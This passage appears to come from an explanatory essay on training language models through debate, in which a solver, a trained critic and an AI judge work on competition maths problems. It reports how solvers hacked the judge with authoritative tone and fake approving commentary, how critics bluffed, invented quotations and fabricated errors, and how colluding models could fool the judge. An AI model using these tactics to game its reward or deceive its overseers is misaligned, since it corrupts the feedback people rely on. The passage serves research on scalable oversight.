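In the version with a critic, the same policy, with a different prompt, also writes a short critique of the solution, which the judge reads before voting. The policy's reward as solver is again r, and its reward as critic is 1 − r. If six of the eight votes accept the solution, the solver gets 0.75 and the critic 0.25. In both versions, the researchers kept the correct answers out of training and used them only to measure the results.

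In a post about the experiment, Kenton and colleagues explain that after training they would deploy only the solver's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. They compare the critic to a motivated defence attorney who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts are. The critic may even lie, and they would still consider the protocol to be working if the solver's answers were correct. The critics in the previous section had a different job, which was to inform the rater.

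### Reward, accuracy and the judge's reliability

Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which compares its verdicts with the true answers:

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

As before, TP and TN count the judge's correct acceptances and rejections, and FP and FN its mistaken ones. A perfect judge has an MCC of 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth has an MCC of 0. In an invented example, 70 of 100 solutions are right. If the judge accepts 65 of the right solutions and 10 of the wrong ones, the MCC is 0.63. If it later accepts 69 of the right solutions and 25 of the wrong ones, the MCC drops to 0.29. The solver's average reward rises from 0.75 to 0.94, although it solves no more problems.

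Without a critic, the real runs had the same result or a worse one. The reward kept rising and the judge's MCC fell steadily, while accuracy rose and then declined. With a critic, the MCC took much longer to fall, the reward rose less, and accuracy stayed near its peak.

Without a critic, the policy learned to rely on shortcuts and an authoritative tone. It sometimes declared a problem flawed, and it added commentary written as if the judge or a critic were approving the solution. This commentary appeared in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete, and in almost all of them by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

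One published example is a problem about a secretary's in-tray. A boss adds nine numbered letters, in order, to the top of a pile during the day, and the secretary types whichever letter is on top. By lunch letter 8 has been typed, and the problem asks how many typing orders are possible for the afternoon. The solver assumed that letter 9 always arrives after lunch and is typed first. That gives one order for each subset of letters 1 to 7 that could remain, or 2⁷ = 128. But letter 9 might have been typed before lunch or arrive at any point in the afternoon. If k of the earlier letters remain, there are k + 2 possible orders instead of one, so the correct total is 704. The judge retraced the solver's steps, repeated its assumption and accepted the answer.

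A critic is useful when it can point to an error like that one. In another example, from the version with a critic, the solver had to find the smallest possible value of a product. It worked out a lower limit for one quantity and assumed the quantity could reach it. The critic pointed out in a few sentences that no valid numbers reach that limit. The judge checked the objection and rejected the answer.

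### Where the 45% comes from

| Source of the solver's reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge reads the solution only | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge also reads a critique | 4 | 74.7% |
| Program compares the answer with the true one | 1 | 77.3% |

The bottom row is an approximate ceiling, since its reward contains no errors of judgement about the final answer. Kenton and colleagues report that the critic recovered 45% of the gap between the judge and this ceiling:

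(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%

The percentage sounds more impressive than the two-point gain behind it, and small errors would change it considerably. If the middle figure were one point lower, the critic would have recovered 24% of the gap, and if it were one point higher, 67%. Kenton and colleagues report an interval that extends about a point below that figure. They also warn that their statistics overstate certainty, because the analysis treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. The ceiling comes from a single run.

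But comparing peaks also understates how much the critic helped. Finding the peak requires the true answers, and a developer who had those would not need a judge. A developer without them would see the reward climbing and probably train past the peak, losing accuracy without knowing it. With a critic, stopping late did little harm over the length of these runs. Kenton and colleagues consider this stability more important than the higher peak, which seems right.

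With the critic, the solver also took longer to reach its best accuracy, because roughly half of each training batch went to the critic's role and the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two-player training stable. Accuracy then levelled off below the ceiling, and the researchers don't know why.

### Why an opponent changes the incentive

A simplified model shows how a critic that objects to everything can still make the solver more accurate. Suppose the solver has become so persuasive that the judge accepts 90% of its solutions whether they are right or wrong. Being right then earns it nothing extra. Now add a critic whose objection overturns an acceptance with probability t if the solution is wrong and f if it is right. The solver's average rewards are

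right solution: 0.9 · (1 − f)

wrong solution: 0.9 · (1 − t)

so a right solution earns 0.9 · (t − f) more than a wrong one. With t = 0.6 and f = 0.2, the rewards are 0.72 and 0.36, and the solver has a strong reason to get the answer right.

Training the critic against the model works even if the critic is dishonest, as long as its objections succeed more often against wrong solutions than against right ones. They probably will if the judge checks them, because a wrong solution contains a real error for the critic to point out. "AI Safety via Debate" makes a similar claim, that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

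Now suppose the critic finds a way of writing that sways the judge nine times out of ten, whether or not the objection is sound. Both t and f are then 0.9, so right and wrong solutions both earn 0.09, and training no longer favours the right ones. The judge is as easy to fool as before, but now the critic fools it into rejecting right answers, instead of the model fooling it into accepting wrong ones.

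Training gives the critic an incentive to find such a method, because its reward is 1 − r even when the solution is right. If the solver is right 74% of the time and the judge never makes a mistake, the critic's average reward is 0.26 however well it argues. It can raise that average only by getting right answers rejected, and the reward it can get honestly shrinks as the solver improves.

### When the critic exploits the judge

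Something like this happened in the preliminary runs. The critic's responses grew much longer, the judge favoured long critiques, and the critic soon won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues report that the solver's accuracy collapsed.

The researchers fixed this by penalising critiques that exceeded a word limit, which was 50, 100 or 150 words depending on the run. They did not limit the length of the critic's private reasoning. Training stayed stable under all three limits, and the results above come from these runs. Kenton and colleagues think that without some such restriction, "hacking the judge is probably the default result" of debate training.

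Even within the limits, the critic often argued badly. It found steps that the solver had skipped or failed to justify, but it also quibbled over the wording of problems and used bold type, capital letters and demands that the judge rule against the solver. The researchers call these "silly, surface level attempts to convince the judge". These tactics occasionally won some of the eight votes but seldom a majority. In one case, the solver had correctly found all the values that put three logarithms in a geometric sequence, but the critic accused it of contradicting itself. The judge reworked the algebra and dismissed the objection.

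A word limit is a crude remedy because it restricts sound criticism too. Some errors take more than 150 words to explain to a weaker judge, so a critic held to that limit can't expose them. The critic also keeps an advantage under the limit, because it can tailor its attack to the finished solution, while the solver has to write a solution that will withstand any attack.

Part of the trouble may be that this judge was hard to persuade of the truth. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues trained only the critic, using the true answers and a fixed model's solutions. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so correctly, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. It could learn to recognise many errors but had trouble convincing the judge of them. Elasky and colleagues thought a critic needed to be better than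 the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. That advantage may not be enough if the judge's feedback is too noisy or its first impression too firm.

At about the same time, another group trained a solver and critic on an easier set of competition problems, with a small Llama model as the judge. According to Kenton and colleagues, accuracy rose but the critic exploited the judge with spurious critiques. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions as training went on. In a longer version of the game, the critic learned to approve of the solution at first and then denounce it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

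In the simplified model, accuracy can keep rising while the judge gets worse, as long as t stays above f. With t = 0.95 and f = 0.85, the judge rejects most right solutions, but a right one still earns 0.135 on average and a wrong one only 0.045. The incentive to produce right solutions is weaker than before, and it disappears if f reaches t.

That experiment is less informative about reward hacking by the solver, because accuracy also rose without a critic, so there was no decline for a critic to prevent. Kenton and colleagues point out that the starting model could already solve most of its problems, and they think this is why the other group limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens. The published curves came from a single random seed, so the ranking of the methods could change with more runs.

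Guan and Hou's *When Debate Fails* (2026) gives a further reason for caution. They trained models to play a different debate game, in which an estimator evaluates the claims of competing provers. The questions were about long texts and had checkable answers. Guan and Hou took care to match the rewards to the assumptions of the underlying theory, but the incentives still went wrong in practice.

### Giving the solver a reply

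If false objections are the main weakness, letting the solver answer them should help, since a good reply lowers f. Kenton and colleagues tested this with a weaker judge. They switched off the judge's private reasoning and limited its written response to under fifty words, so it was unlikely to solve the problems on its own.

The weak judge's MCC fell fastest when it read only the solution, more slowly when it also read a critique, and most slowly when the solver could also reply to the critique. Accuracy followed the same order. With a critique and a reply, accuracy under the weak judge was nearly the same as under the standard judge with a critique alone. In preliminary runs, adding a reply had made no difference for the standard judge.

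The transcripts are less encouraging than the curves. When the judge was weak, the critic mostly bluffed, inventing quotations from the solution or claiming that the solver had misread the problem. The solver's replies also became aggressive, though they sometimes served their purpose. In one case, the critic told the judge to look hard at a derivative without naming any error, the solver answered that the calculation was standard and correct, and the judge agreed with the solver.

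Elasky and colleagues found no measurable benefit from replies to the critic. But they didn't reward their critic for winning, so it probably made fewer false objections for a reply to correct. Replies may help more once training has taught the critic to make convincing false objections.

### Rewards that override instructions

Kenton and colleagues also told the players to mislead. They prompted the solver to write a convincing solution with a wrong final answer. At first the solver did so, sometimes even mentioning its instructions in the solution. Accuracy started much lower than usual, but after about a fifth of the training the solver had learned to ignore the prompt. Accuracy then reached roughly the same peak as in the ordinary runs, both with and without a critic. The critic again helped keep the judge reliable.

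The researchers suggest that solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a wrong answer. If so, the result is encouraging evidence about the reward, though they call the test mild. A model that has only read an instruction to deceive may stop deceiving much more easily than one that learned to deceive in earlier training.

Instructions to be honest were just as weak. The critic's usual prompt called it an "Honest Broker" and told it to confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training, but by the end it rarely conceded anything and behaved like a critic prompted to make the strongest case against the solution, as one would expect given that the reward was the same under both prompts. With the weak judge, a critic prompted to mislead fabricated errors throughout training, and the judge kept accepting them. The solver's accuracy still improved about as much as usual.

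This depends on both players trying to win. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that already misaligned models could cooperate to fool the judge, and that debate would then not ensure a correct answer. They hope to avoid this by starting with models that don't collude and rewarding each role for beating the other.

### Whether the critic needs training at all

Kenton and colleagues also tried fixed critics, which read the solutions but did not train. In these preliminary runs, the solver did no better than it did without a critic, and they concluded that training the two roles together is essential. Arcadia Alignment found nearly the opposite in its best-of-N experiments. An ordinary critic generally helped, and choosing the most damaging critiques added almost nothing.

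A difference between the two methods could explain this. For each solution, Arcadia Alignment generated 50 critiques and had the judge score every pair. It then calculated which solution would win if the solver picked the best of n and the critic picked the worst of m. Strengthening one player without the other is cheaper this way than through training, although a full set with replies still cost about $500 per question.

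But this procedure picks winners separately for each question, so nothing the solver finds on one question carries over to the next, as it would in training. A trained solver that succeeds on one problem by posing as an approving judge can do the same on all of them, as Kenton and colleagues' solver eventually did. When they trained on only a fifth of their problems, learning to convince the judge carried over to new problems more easily than learning mathematics did. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are much the same from one question to another, while mathematical skills are more specific. A fixed critic may cope with a solver that picks its best attempt at one question and then fail against one that has learned what works over thousands of problems. Arcadia Alignment says its method can't study tricks that work across questions.

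Its transcripts also suggest that a stronger critic is useful when it can find a sound objection. On five of ten programming questions, choosing more damaging critiques improved accuracy, usually because the better critiques contained a numerical counterexample. On another question, no critique had a working counterexample, and choosing the most damaging ones made accuracy worse. In terms of the simplified model, selecting for persuasion raises t when a sound objection is available, but otherwise it mostly selects more convincing unsound objections.

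An objection can succeed even when part of it is false. One program used a formula for the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a network. In a weak critique, the critic tried several small cases and found that the formula seemed to match each time, and the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being right. In a stronger critique, the critic tried a network of a centre and two neighbours, where the formula gives 6, and said the right value was 4. The judge's estimate dropped to zero. The right value is 5, so the critic was right to reject the formula but had miscalculated.

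Arcadia Alignment calls its evidence on training the critic inconclusive, and Kenton and colleagues report few details of their fixed critics. Determining the effect of training the critic would require full training runs against both fixed and trained critics, with the same solver, judge and problems.

### Human raters, unclear answers and sycophancy

The judge in these training experiments was always a language model, so they test RLAIF, and RLHF only indirectly. People could not vote eight times on every solution in a training run of this size. Kenton and colleagues expect people to design the debate rules and audit the results instead. When developers do train on human judgements, they fit a reward model to those judgements and use it to train the policy, so a trained critic would learn to exploit the reward model's errors as well as the raters'.

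People may also respond to an opponent differently than models do. Carro and colleagues tried pooling several judges' verdicts after a debate. With weighted votes, human accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, while none of the pooling methods significantly improved the accuracy of groups of models. This suggests that a varied panel of people might be harder to exploit than eight votes from one model, which share that model's consistent errors. However, the debaters had never trained against those judges, so the results can't show how accurately people would judge when facing a critic that had.

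It also matters that the subject is mathematics, because a judge can often check an objection to a calculation line by line, which keeps t above f. A contractor who reads an answer about a rare disease and a critique saying that the drug is wrong may be unable to check either. Objections might then succeed about equally often against right and wrong answers, and the critic would add little except noise.

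The experiment made the judge's task harder than necessary, though, because the judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, not whether the reasoning was sound. A solution can contain a mistake and still end in the right number, so a judge who accepts the critic's objection may still have to solve the problem to reach a verdict.

Checkable answers also helped the researchers, who could see that accuracy collapsed when critiques had no word limit and recovered when they added one. On a task with no known answers, a developer would notice the critic winning nearly every time but would find it harder to tell whether it should. For such tasks, Kenton and colleagues propose training with smaller models and using a stronger judge, kept out of the training, as a stand-in for known answers.

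They leave sycophancy to future work, and a mathematics problem that includes no user's opinion could not have tested for it. An opponent might help, because it has an incentive to point out that an answer repeats the user's mistake, but only if the judge is willing to accept the objection. Suppose the rater holds the same false belief as the user. An objection to an answer that agrees with them might succeed 30% of the time, and an objection to a correction 60% of the time. Under the simplified model, agreement would earn 0.63 and correction 0.36, whereas both earned 0.9 without a critic, so the opponent would have created a reward for sycophancy.
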